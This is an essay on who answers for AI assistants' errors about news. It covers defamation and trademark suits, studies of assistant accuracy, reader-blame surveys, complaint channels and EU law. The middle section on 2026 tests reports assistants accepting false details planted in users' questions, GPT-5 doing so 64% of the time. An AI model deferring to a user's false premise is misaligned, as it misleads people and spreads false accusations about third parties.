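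Walters sued, and in May 2025 a state trial judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. She found that a reader in Riehl's position couldn't reasonably have taken the text as fact, because Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings and could compare the summary with the lawsuit. She also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. Walters admitted that the text hadn't harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

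The ruling conflicts with the Munich court's over the value of warnings, but it applies less to the deputy treasurer's case than OpenAI might like. Only one person read the false claim about Walters, and he didn't believe it, whereas the resident believed the sentence about the deputy treasurer. If he were her landlord, she might be able to show real losses.

Jeffery Battle's case against Microsoft ended without a ruling on the text Bing produced. Battle, who runs a business teaching people about aerospace, complained that Bing had merged him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. In 2024 a federal judge sent the case to private arbitration because Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms as a user. The same could happen to the deputy treasurer. She can go to court if she has no contract with the developer, but if she has an account with the company, she may have given up that right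 without noticing.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, probably has the strongest claim of the group. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI-generated answers containing the false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading it, so the company can claim the kind of loss Walters couldn't. The two sides spent part of the first year arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court.

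Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its assistant had generated claims that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He was in Tennessee that day, and says he told Meta about the error months before he sued. Meta settled in August 2025, a senior executive apologised publicly, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias. In October 2025 he sued Google for $15 million over AI-generated accusations that he had committed serious crimes, including sexual assault. PPC Land's report on the Munich judgment mentions the Google and Wolf River suits but reports no ruling in either.

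Settlements may be the main reason there is so little law on this. Meta may have thought it cheaper to hire its critic than to risk losing on Section 230, and a developer with many users has more to fear from a bad precedent than from one plaintiff.

### Fault in a system with no state of mind

Even without Section 230, an American plaintiff has to show that the speaker was at fault. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The deputy treasurer probably counts as a public official, because she has some control over public money. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care.

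These tests assume that a person decided to publish. It is hard to see how a language model could have serious doubts about a sentence in the sense the law requires. Courts will probably look for a person at the company instead, but nobody there had read the sentence about the deputy treasurer, so nobody knew it was false.

She could reply that the company had the truth, because its software had retrieved the paper's story with the word "questioned" in it. *Sullivan* may weaken that argument. The New York Times had published an advertisement with several errors, and news stories in its own files would have exposed some of them. The Supreme Court decided that having those stories didn't amount to knowledge, which had to be in the minds of the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. If that reasoning applies to retrieval, a correct passage in the system wouldn't prove that anyone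 at the company knew the truth.

This changes once the deputy treasurer has sent the developer a letter with the police statement attached, because somebody there then knows that the accusation is false. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh argued that a company which then does nothing could be acting with actual malice. If the company could have blocked the accusation and didn't try, it seems a weak excuse to say that each answer is new and unpredictable.

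Negligence is easier to adapt, because a court can examine how the company designed the product. A plaintiff could ask whether a careful developer would have checked sentences that link named people to crimes. Walters's case failed partly because he offered no evidence of what other developers would have done differently. OpenAI had shown that it worked to reduce errors, and the judge didn't accept that releasing a product known to make mistakes was negligent in itself. A later plaintiff could do better by showing that a competitor already checks sentences like these and that the check works.

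The German publishers didn't need to prove fault to get an order to stop. The Munich judges considered only what an unbiased, reasonable reader would understand, not what anyone at Google had intended. If the publishers had wanted compensation, fault would have mattered in Germany too. An American court could therefore agree with the Munich judgment about whose statement an overview is and still rule for Google.

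### Suits over invented articles

News organisations have also sued over false statements, mostly ones that carried their names. They rely on trademark law, usually alongside a much larger copyright claim. One trademark claim, false designation of origin, applies when a company uses a name in a way likely to confuse people about who produced or approved something. Another, dilution, protects famous names from uses that damage their reputation, even if nobody is confused.

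| Suit | Invented text that the news organisation describes | Progress by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI (2023) | A Times article linking orange juice to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer | Most claims went ahead |
| Daily News and seven other papers v. Microsoft and OpenAI (2024) | Denver Post research suggesting that smoking can cure asthma | A judge let the dilution claims go ahead |
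| Dow Jones and the New York Post v. Perplexity (2024) | Extra paragraphs added to a genuine New York Post article | A judge refused to dismiss the case or move it |
| Fourteen publishers v. Cohere, a Canadian developer (2025) | A Guardian article that mixed up the 2023 attack on the Nova festival in Israel with a 2020 shooting in Nova Scotia | A judge refused to dismiss the trademark claims |

The New York Times brought a similar case against Perplexity in December 2025. All of these rulings came at an early stage, when a judge decides only whether a claim would be legally valid if the plaintiff's account of the facts were true. No judge in these rulings found that a developer had broken trademark law.

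The suits show that the law offers a remedy for false attribution, at least in theory, such as when a newspaper's name appears above a claim about asthma that it never made. The local paper could probably bring only part of such a case, because dilution law protects only names that the general public across the United States would recognise. It might still argue that the link made readers think its reporters had written that police charged the deputy treasurer.

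Trademark law protects the paper's name, though, not the truth of the sentence. The developer could satisfy the paper by removing only the link. The deputy treasurer would then be worse off, because the accusation would remain and the resident could no longer easily find the story that contradicts it.

### What a court can't decide

A court can rule on a news answer only if somebody has a legal right to complain, and most bad answers don't give anyone that right. The Copilot answer that relied on a bird flu article from 2006 misled its reader but defamed nobody. The surgeons in Frankfurt lost because the overview they found misleading wasn't false overall. The Munich judges banned an opinion because it rested on a false factual claim, so they would probably have allowed a slanted opinion based on true facts.

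Bias in favour of someone is even less likely to reach a judge. In July 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, ran almost 4,500 searches about three state elections. According to *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org, it found that Google's overviews often described candidates' positions in positive rather than neutral terms, and that nearly half of the links went to fewer than ten sources. An editor would want to know why her political coverage read like that. But a candidate is unlikely to sue over a flattering summary, and a voter who wanted a neutral one would struggle to show that anybody had violated his rights.

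Liability and editorial responsibility can also fall on different people. A Swedish printer may be liable for a libel if nobody above him in the chain of responsibility can be, but that doesn't make him an editor. A newspaper that misspells a schoolgirl's name will usually print a correction, though she could never win a case over it.

Even when courts find a developer liable, they offer less than an editor would. The Munich and Aachen judges ordered Google to stop repeating false claims, but not to find the people who had read those claims and tell them the truth. An American court might award the deputy treasurer money after several years. A decent editor would have corrected the story the next morning, and would also have listened to complaints that no judge would hear. If the assistant had correctly said the deputy treasurer was "questioned" but left out her eleven colleagues, she could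 fairly have complained to an editor but would almost certainly have had no legal case.

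## Where the errors arise and whom readers blame

To estimate how often AI assistants get the news wrong, researchers have asked them hundreds or thousands of questions and checked the replies, since a handful of lawsuits can't establish the rate. Some also tried to work out where the mistakes came from.

### Same-day news in February 2026

The most useful independent test so far took place over two weeks in February 2026. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected each day's top articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. A language model turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about specific details, such as a figure or a place. Six assistants answered the questions using web search, usually within a day of the article's publication. Most of the researchers work at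 Stanford University. None works for a news organisation, but two have ties to the AI company Together AI.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, xAI's Grok 4 95.0%, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 85.0%. In 2022 the best systems scored about 60% on a roughly similar test.

The resident's question about the council's money was open-ended, though, with no list of five possible answers. When the researchers also had the assistants answer in their own words, on one day in April, the average score fell from about 87% to about 71%. BBC articles are also easier to find online than most. The assistants' searches tended to fail on very local details and on people whom few outlets had covered, which fits the deputy treasurer's case fairly well.

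The assistants did worst in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. When the questions were in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but assistants answered from English sources that gave 10% to 12%. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse.

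Between them, the six assistants gave 1,497 wrong answers. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models vote on what had caused each one.

| What went wrong | Share of errors | What it might look like in the deputy treasurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing useful | 38.8% | The software never finds the paper's story |
| The search found a different source with different details | 32.7% | It finds a story about last year's audit |
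| The answer was badly formatted | 9.2% | No equivalent, because this is a scoring problem |
| The model overrode what the search had found | 8.2% | "Charged", because a charge often follows |
| A fact ended up with the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% | The treasurer two counties away |
| The model misread the right source | 3.3% | "Charged", from a story that says police charged nobody |
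| The model confused dates | 1.8% | An old investigation presented as new |
| The model lost or changed a qualifier | 1.5% | "May charge" becomes "charged" |

More than 70% of the errors arose in the search, before the model had the right article. A change from "questioned" to "charged" would probably belong in one of three other categories (overriding, misreading or a lost qualifier), which together make up 13% of the errors.

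That share is probably higher in ordinary use, because an assistant writing a paragraph can invent an accusation, which isn't possible when picking from five options. The second row also needs some caution, because an assistant that faithfully reported a different article still got the question wrong. The three models that sorted the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of them.

The false word could also have come from the resident's own question. The researchers tested a similar case, using English questions in which they had altered one detail. For instance, one article credited an estimate about the Trump administration's policies to the Center for Progressive Reform, but the question credited it to the Heritage Foundation. GPT-5's score dropped from 88% on ordinary questions to 19% on these, barely better than guessing. Grok 4 scored highest on the altered questions, at 70%. GPT-5 accepted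 the false detail 64% of the time, and even Gemini 3 Pro, which was best at detecting false details, accepted them 20% of the time.

These questions were deliberately tricky, so they don't measure how often assistants mislead people who misremember the news. They are still relevant to the claim that the reader is responsible for checking. A resident who rang the paper to ask why police had charged the treasurer would learn immediately that they hadn't, without first having to doubt the premise of his own question.

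### Other tests from 2026

Assistants have done much worse on longer answers about politics. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, and the other three developers didn't comment.

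In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), software splits each answer into separate claims and an AI judge checks them one by one. This method counts errors fairly cautiously, because the judge marks a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicts it, so disputed claims count as true. But a long answer contains many claims, and one wrong date is enough to put it among the 36%. Slightly less than half of the questions came from real people's discussions online. Experts or AI models wrote the rest, partly to expose weaknesses, so a typical user would probably see fewer errors.

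Forum AI also said that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that is right, readers who judge an answer by its links and tone will often trust answers that contain errors.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several assistants the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no assistant repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as voter ID. But some answers presented old information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

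In August, Full Fact (2026) also reported that several models repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims online, both before and after Full Fact published its fact checks. Publishing a correction evidently doesn't ensure that an assistant will use it.

Some of the recent evidence is encouraging. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked AI chatbots and search engines about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. So a list of links isn't always safer for the reader than a composed answer, even if it shows more clearly who wrote what.

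### What the broadcasters measured in 2025

The EBU and BBC study, published in October 2025, is older than these, but it covers more languages and used human rather than AI judges. Broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common questions to the free versions of the four assistants, and some added questions about local stories. They took the common questions from their audiences' actual searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the Pope was Francis and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April 2025.

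271 journalists rated just over 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant produced each one. They judged whether the facts and quotations were accurate, whether the cited sources supported the claims, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. They also looked for missing context and for value judgements the assistant had added to a broadcaster's reporting. For accuracy, an issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

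The headline figure of 45% counts answers with a significant issue of any kind. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, serious accuracy problems 20% and missing context 14%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Context | Quotations, where the answer had any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
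| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |

The 45% figure includes accurate answers that lacked a link, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Sourcing was the most common problem. Gemini accounts for much of the total, and without it the share of answers with a significant issue would be about a third. In 54% of its answers, Gemini named a broadcaster as its source but linked to another source or to nothing. The EBU and BBC think Gemini may have named the broadcasters because the journalists had asked for their own broadcaster's material. If so, people who don't ask for a particular broadcaster's material would see this problem less often.

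The 20% for accuracy is more relevant to the deputy treasurer, and here the four assistants were almost level, at between 18% and 22%.

The BBC had earlier done a smaller study on its own, using 100 questions and answers gathered in December 2024. BBC journalists rated the answers and found significant issues in 51% of them. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors. Digital Content Next (2025) adds that 91% of the answers had at least a minor problem. In the BBC's part of the second study, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with serious accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini and Copilot improved on accuracy, but ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't.

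That comparison uses 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second, and the questions changed between rounds. The first round also used paid versions of three of the assistants, while the second used free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger than it looks.

### How far to trust the broadcasters' figures

The grades may be biased because the broadcasters who marked the answers compete with the assistants and want regulators to act on them. Hiding the assistants' names guarded against bias toward a particular one, such as Perplexity, but not against a general dislike of AI assistants.

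Each broadcaster's team rechecked every issue that its journalists had marked as significant, and the project's central staff checked the data again. These checks would remove unfair complaints more easily than they would catch errors a journalist had missed. Even with these checks, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. The assistants may be worse in some languages, or some journalists may be stricter, and the study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

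The journalists did not rate ordinary newspaper articles in the same way, so it is unclear how many of those would have a significant issue with context. Suzgun and colleagues couldn't compare their assistants with human readers either. Neither study therefore shows whether an assistant is worse than a hurried person with a search engine.

The other weakness is the age of the models. The answers date from May and June 2025, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and developers have released better models since. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* (2025), which carries the broadcasters' press release, reports that they were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Until they do, the 45% is best treated as a record of mid-2025. Forum AI's results suggest that serious errors were still common a year later, though it counted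 them differently.

### Links that don't lead to the story

An assistant can also get the facts right but cite the wrong source. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested only how well AI search tools identify sources. Its researchers gave eight tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, outlet, date and link. They chose extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools were still wrong more than 60% of the time overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and they rarely indicated uncertainty.

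Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montréal, got a similar result that September when he asked seven assistants every day for Québec's five most important stories. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, they gave him 839 links, of which 311 led to an article. The summary fully matched the article in only 142 of those cases.

In February 2026 the assistants cited sources in most of their answers, but Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often an assistant cited sources and how often it was right. GPT-5 gave a link almost every time but ranked fifth out of six for accuracy. If the deputy treasurer's defence relies on the resident following a link to the paper, that link must also work.

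### The assistant's errors and the source's

When an answer was seriously inaccurate, the EBU and BBC asked the journalist whether the assistant had misreported the broadcaster's own content while citing it. The tables for the four assistants add up to 464 seriously inaccurate answers, and the journalist said yes for 288 of them (62%). In those cases the assistant had changed what the broadcaster published, as when "questioned" became "charged".

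The other 176 are harder to sort. Some assistants relied on outdated pages, some misread another organisation's article, and some cited nothing that would explain the claim. The journalists weren't asked whether the source was wrong when published.

The journalists also had no way to record that their own broadcaster had made the mistake, and a journalist who checks an answer against her employer's article will tend to treat the article as correct. Suzgun and colleagues also treated the source as correct, since they scored each answer against the BBC's story. Neither study could therefore find many errors that started in a newsroom, however many there were. There is good evidence that assistants add a lot of errors, but very little about how many they repeat from the news articles they use.

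The share of inherited errors could grow. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated, usually without disclosure. Such articles were more common at small local outlets. If the deputy treasurer's paper published one with the word "charged" in it, an assistant might repeat the word faithfully.

To measure this properly, someone would have to check each wrong answer against the cited article and then the article against the facts, which is slow.

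Some errors didn't start in a newsroom. In June 2025 searchers in Canada found a toddler alive after four days. Roy reports that Grok gave him an answer in which the mother had abandoned the girl beside a highway "in order to go on vacation". No outlet had reported this, so no editor could have prevented the accusation by being more careful.

### Whom readers hold responsible

Readers don't see any of this sorting. They see an answer with a familiar name under it, and many of them blame the name.

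The BBC and the polling company Ipsos asked British adults who should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news, and published the findings alongside the October 2025 study. In *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants*, 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be, and 23% said that news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name even when AI summarisation caused the error. People also blamed AI developers.

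Most people didn't say the news source should be held responsible, and the share who did was lower when the question spelled out that the AI had made the mistake (23%, compared with 35%). Some of the 35% may have pictured a newspaper publishing its own AI summary, and they would be right to blame it for that. But 23% is still a lot of people to hold the local paper responsible for a word it never printed.

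In the same research, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Just over a third of British adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, rising to almost half of those under 35. The EBU and BBC report describes these people as trusting AI "completely", but the press release omits that word. The difference matters because someone who generally trusts AI summaries may still check one that accuses a neighbour of a crime.

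The EBU and BBC quote the survey's explanation that readers blame a trusted source named in an answer because it "should protect how your work is represented". That is reasonable to expect of a newspaper that can choose its partners, but too much to ask of one whose name an assistant uses without permission.

A newspaper can try to protect its name by blocking the assistants, but its stories will still reach their users through other sources. In the February 2026 test, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never cited the BBC, which restricts scraping. They still answered 85% and 90% of the questions about its stories correctly, mostly from other sources. A small paper that blocked them might stop getting blamed, but that would not have helped the deputy treasurer, and the resident would have lost his link to the one accurate report.

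Ipsos found a similar attitude in a separate online survey of 2,000 people in the UK about AI in the media. Its *Generative AI and Audiences* reports that 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but that people still hold media brands directly responsible. That seems fair when a broadcaster uses AI in its own programmes, because its editors can decide not to. But readers may also hold media brands responsible for an assistant that no broadcaster controls.

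### A trusted name and an unopened link

The paper's name also makes the false sentence more believable. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports on an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body. More than 90% trusted the answer when they completely trusted the cited source, around 25% when they felt neutral about it, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it.

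Reeves, writing for the AOP, uses this to argue that publishers give AI companies something valuable, for which AOP members want to be paid. The survey shows only a correlation, and some people may trust both newspapers and AI more than others do. But the pattern is plausible, and it is bad for the deputy treasurer if the resident trusts the local paper.

He could find the mistake by opening the story, but few people open the links. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after seeing a page with a summary. Pew counted searches of every kind, and someone reading about a crime in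 his own town may be more curious than someone looking up a recipe. Still, the difference would have to be very large for most readers to see the original article.

The EBU and BBC cite another Pew survey in which only 24% of Americans who get news from AI chatbots said they find it easy to tell what is true.

This limits what we can learn from the blame figures. A reader who hasn't opened the article can't know whether the newspaper or the assistant wrote "charged". If he later learns that police never charged anybody, he has to guess who made the error, with only the assistant's confident wording and the newspaper's name under the sentence to go on. Many readers will guess wrong, through little fault of their own.

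### Why blame doesn't decide who should answer

A survey can show whom people expect to answer for an error, but not who can correct it. If the public holds the local paper's editor accountable for the assistant's false sentence, the editor is punished and the sentence remains uncorrected.

He could publish a notice saying that police have charged nobody and that an AI assistant got it wrong. His regular readers would see it, but the resident who asked the assistant may not. The notice would also tell several thousand people about an accusation that perhaps only one person had heard.

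Misplaced blame also weakens the developer's reasons to improve. If readers direct some of their anger over a bad answer at the newspaper, the developer suffers less for producing it. This effect is limited because people blame developers too, and a developer whose assistant was constantly wrong would lose customers. But a newspaper can't easily escape an assistant that keeps citing it, even though users can leave one they distrust.

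Letting news organisations carry a little of the blame has some merit, because it gives them a reason to watch how assistants use their work and to complain when it goes wrong. A developer is also more likely to listen to the BBC than to a deputy treasurer. Without worry about their reputations, 22 broadcasters might never have had 271 journalists check assistants' answers. Sharing the blame works much less well for a small paper, which has nobody to spare for such checking.

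A person who says that a newspaper is "responsible" might also mean that it caused the error, that it should help correct it, or just that it should be more careful about whom it associates with. The deputy treasurer could agree with the last of these and still want the developer to correct the sentence. She could also think that the resident should have opened the link before he told his neighbours.

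Opinion could shift fairly quickly if assistants labeled the sentences they wrote more clearly, or if people learned from one notorious case how the answers are produced. Even then, only the developer could correct the assistant's answers.

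## What happens when someone complains about a wrong answer

Three people have reason to complain about the word "charged". The resident believed it, the deputy treasurer is the person it describes, and the local editor's paper is named under a sentence his reporter didn't write. Each would have to complain to the developer first, by a different route.

### Where the three of them can go

The resident can start a complaint most easily, because the answer is on his screen. According to OpenAI's instructions for reporting content, he can tap the thumbs-down icon under a ChatGPT message and choose "Safety or Legal concern" from a list. He can tap a similar icon under a Google AI Overview, pick a category of problem and describe the problem in a text box. Google says this feedback helps it improve the overviews. Neither company promises in these instructions to tell him whether he was right,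 so he would learn more by ringing the paper.

The deputy treasurer can't press either button, because the message is in somebody else's account. OpenAI gives outsiders a web form for reporting content. Its *Transparency & content moderation* says the company aims to review such reports "as quickly as possible" and will tell people whether it took action "as appropriate". The policy describes an appeal only for users whose own content or account OpenAI has acted against, so it offers her no appeal if OpenAI rejects her report, though she could send another one.

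In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran a small test of the form. It used an account in the name of an invented 13-year-old in Dublin to report 20 ChatGPT replies about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI sent one response within two weeks, and it didn't indicate which report it was about. The test is a year old and didn't involve news, but OpenAI probably wasn't much quicker to answer complaints about news.

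A privacy request suits the deputy treasurer better. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on 24 August 2026, invites people to ask for the correction or removal of false information about them in ChatGPT's output. OpenAI will consider these requests based on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models", whereas a newspaper editor would not make a correction depend on technical limits.

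OpenAI received 76,626 correction requests from users around the world during 2024, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). It granted nearly 99% of them at least in part and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. But OpenAI doesn't separate requests about false answers from requests about account details, so these figures don't show how well it handles false answers. Most of the requests may well have come from people who wanted to fix a misspelled name.

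OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, a page of questions and answers, explains how to get a website into ChatGPT's search results, how to keep it out and how to count the visitors ChatGPT sends. It gives no address for an outlet whose story ChatGPT has got wrong, so the editor of the local paper would have to use the general form.

He might also worry that other people will use that form to report his paper. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review websites that people report and apply filters so that ChatGPT doesn't rely on unreliable ones. That would help if a site had botched a rewrite of his story. But the resident might discover that nobody charged the deputy treasurer, assume the paper got it wrong and report the paper. OpenAI would presumably look into the report before filtering anything, but it doesn't say whether it would ask the editor.

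Bigger outlets have had trouble too. In late 2024 the Columbia Journalism Review published a test in which ChatGPT credited a quotation from a reader's letter in the Orlando Sentinel to a Time article published ten days before the letter. Mat Honan, the editor of MIT Technology Review, said of such errors that "there's so little recourse", according to The Decoder. The researchers concluded that publishers couldn't ensure that ChatGPT showed their work correctly, even if they had a contract with OpenAI. Many more publishers have since signed licensing deals, which at least give them someone to contact about errors.

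The other companies handle complaints in much the same way. Microsoft, Perplexity and Anthropic all put feedback buttons in their products and take legal complaints separately. Anthropic's *Designated point of contact for users in the EU* directs European users to its support chat. Google has had a legal form for the AI features on YouTube, and a 2024 version of its *AI Legal Complaint* warned that filling in the form "does not guarantee that any action will be taken".

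| Channel | Reply promised | Deadline | Reasons for the decision | Published correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button in ChatGPT | No | None | No | No |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | "As appropriate" | "As quickly as possible" | Not to the person who reports | No |
| OpenAI's privacy requests | OpenAI will "consider" the request | None in the policy; usually a month under EU law | Under EU law, if OpenAI refuses | No |
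| Thumbs-down button under an AI Overview | No | None | No | No |
| Anthropic's support chat for EU users | No | None | No | No |

### How Google handled the Munich complaint

The Munich publishers had lawyers and a false claim that was fairly easy to check. On 2 February 2026 the lawyers sent Google a letter, and emailed a copy, demanding that it stop showing the overview and sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the text came back. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, according to Munich Regional Court I. They filled in the form. The publishers said a search on 10 February still produced an overview that was similar in the main points. On 24 February, 22 days after the letter, Google asked for more information. It still hadn't decided on the complaint.

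Google defended this in court, according to the full German judgment, LG München I (2026). It argued that neither the letter nor the form had shown a violation recognisable at first glance. It said it couldn't know that the publishers had no connection with the dubious companies, and that the publishers hadn't explained why the other claims were false. This argument has some merit, because real fraudsters hire lawyers too, and a company that deleted whatever a lawyer's letter objected to would delete a lot of true warnings. But Google could have compared the overview with the pages it cited, and the judges found that it hadn't done so even after the complaints. An employee might have needed ten minutes to see that the law firm's article never mentioned the publishers.

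During the dispute, later versions of the overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishing house with the dubious company, which is close to what a decent editor would have printed. Google attributed the change to a machine-learning revision and didn't concede that the publishers had been right. It argued that the judges no longer needed to ban the old text. They banned it anyway, because a system like this could produce the claims again and nobody could reliably rule that out, PPC Land reports. Their order came on 28 May, 115 days after the letter.

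The deputy treasurer could save some time by submitting the form on the first day with the screenshot, the exact question and a police statement. She would have to repeat this for every assistant that got her story wrong.

### The BBC and Apple

The BBC was well known and could prove Apple's error without an investigation. In December 2024 Apple had just launched a feature in Britain that used AI to condense a stack of iPhone notifications into a line or two. On 13 December the BBC reported that the feature had put the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" under the BBC's name. Prosecutors had charged Mangione with murdering an American health insurance executive, but he hadn't shot himself and the BBC had never said he had. Apple's summaries weren't news answers, since nobody had asked a question, but the BBC was in the same position as the local paper.

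The BBC complained to Apple and asked for a fix. Apple declined to comment and left the summary feature running. In early January, users of the BBC's apps read in the summaries that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, before he had played the final, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The story behind the Nadal summary was about a Brazilian player.

Apple first responded publicly on 6 January, 24 days after the BBC's report. Although the BBC had complained about a false statement, Apple promised a software update that would make clearer when a notification was an AI summary, and encouraged people to report any they found unexpected. Ten days later it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, first in a test version of its software and then for everyone later that month. It brought them back in the autumn of 2025 with a warning that a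 summary might change the meaning of a headline.

The BBC got a result in about five weeks. By then press freedom groups had joined in and newspapers around the world had covered the story, which probably influenced Apple more than the original complaint did. The editor of a small-town paper can't arrange that kind of pressure. Apple stopped the errors by switching off the whole category, but it isn't known to have sent a correction to the people who had read that Mangione shot himself. The BBC told them it was false, as far as it could, in its own news reports.

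### Data protection law and the Holmen case

If the deputy treasurer lived in the European Union, she could ask a company to correct errors in its data about her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which also requires companies to keep personal data accurate. The Munich publishers lacked this right because the GDPR protects people but not companies. The company normally has a month to respond, with up to two more for difficult requests. If it refuses, it has to give reasons and tell her that she can go to a regulator or a court. On paper, these duties are much closer to an editor's than anything the developers offer voluntarily.

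The complaint process has been slow in practice. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). He had done none of this, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number of his children, so an acquaintance could easily have believed it.

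noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, took up his case. In noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March of that year, it accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR's rule on accuracy. It wants regulators to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model so that it stops producing such stories. The case has since gone to the Irish regulator, which leads on OpenAI because the company has its European base in Dublin. More than a year and a half after the filing, noyb still lists the case as pending, and the last step in its log is an update from the Irish regulator on 30 June 2025.

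noyb had already complained in 2024 about a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct such a detail and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. The Austrian regulator decided that the case wasn't its alone to handle, and it also ended up in Ireland, where it reached a complaints unit in January 2025. In a copy of noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* from the end of that year, the case was still open.

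Holmen's problem has mostly gone away. By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT had started searching the web when people asked about him, and it no longer repeated the murder story. OpenAI had made this change for all users, and Holmen happened to benefit. noyb objects that the model may still contain the false story and might repeat it to a user who has turned web search off. Outsiders can't easily test this, which is one reason to want a regulator with access to the system.

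The GDPR also requires a company that corrects personal data to tell each recipient of the wrong version, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Read literally, "each recipient" includes the resident who asked an assistant about the council's money, so the developer might have to tell him about the correction. No regulator seems to have applied the rule to a chatbot's answer yet, and a developer would certainly argue that this would take disproportionate effort.

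Newspapers are exempt from much of this, because EU countries must make exceptions for journalism. A developer that claimed to be doing journalism might escape some of these duties too. That claim would be awkward for a company that says it isn't a publisher. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice also suggested that a search engine couldn't rely on the exemption even where the newspaper it linked to could.

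### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most detailed complaint procedures of any law in this field, but they cover content that users post. A hosting service, which stores material for its users, must let anyone report an item as illegal. It must then confirm receipt and tell that person its decision without undue delay. An online platform such as a social network must also run a free internal complaints system. If that fails, the person can go to a certified out-of-court body, whose decision isn't binding.

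Nobody knows for certain which of these duties cover ChatGPT's search feature. Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first AI chatbot to be given such a label. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the search feature's average at 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September. OpenAI has to comply with the extra rules by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

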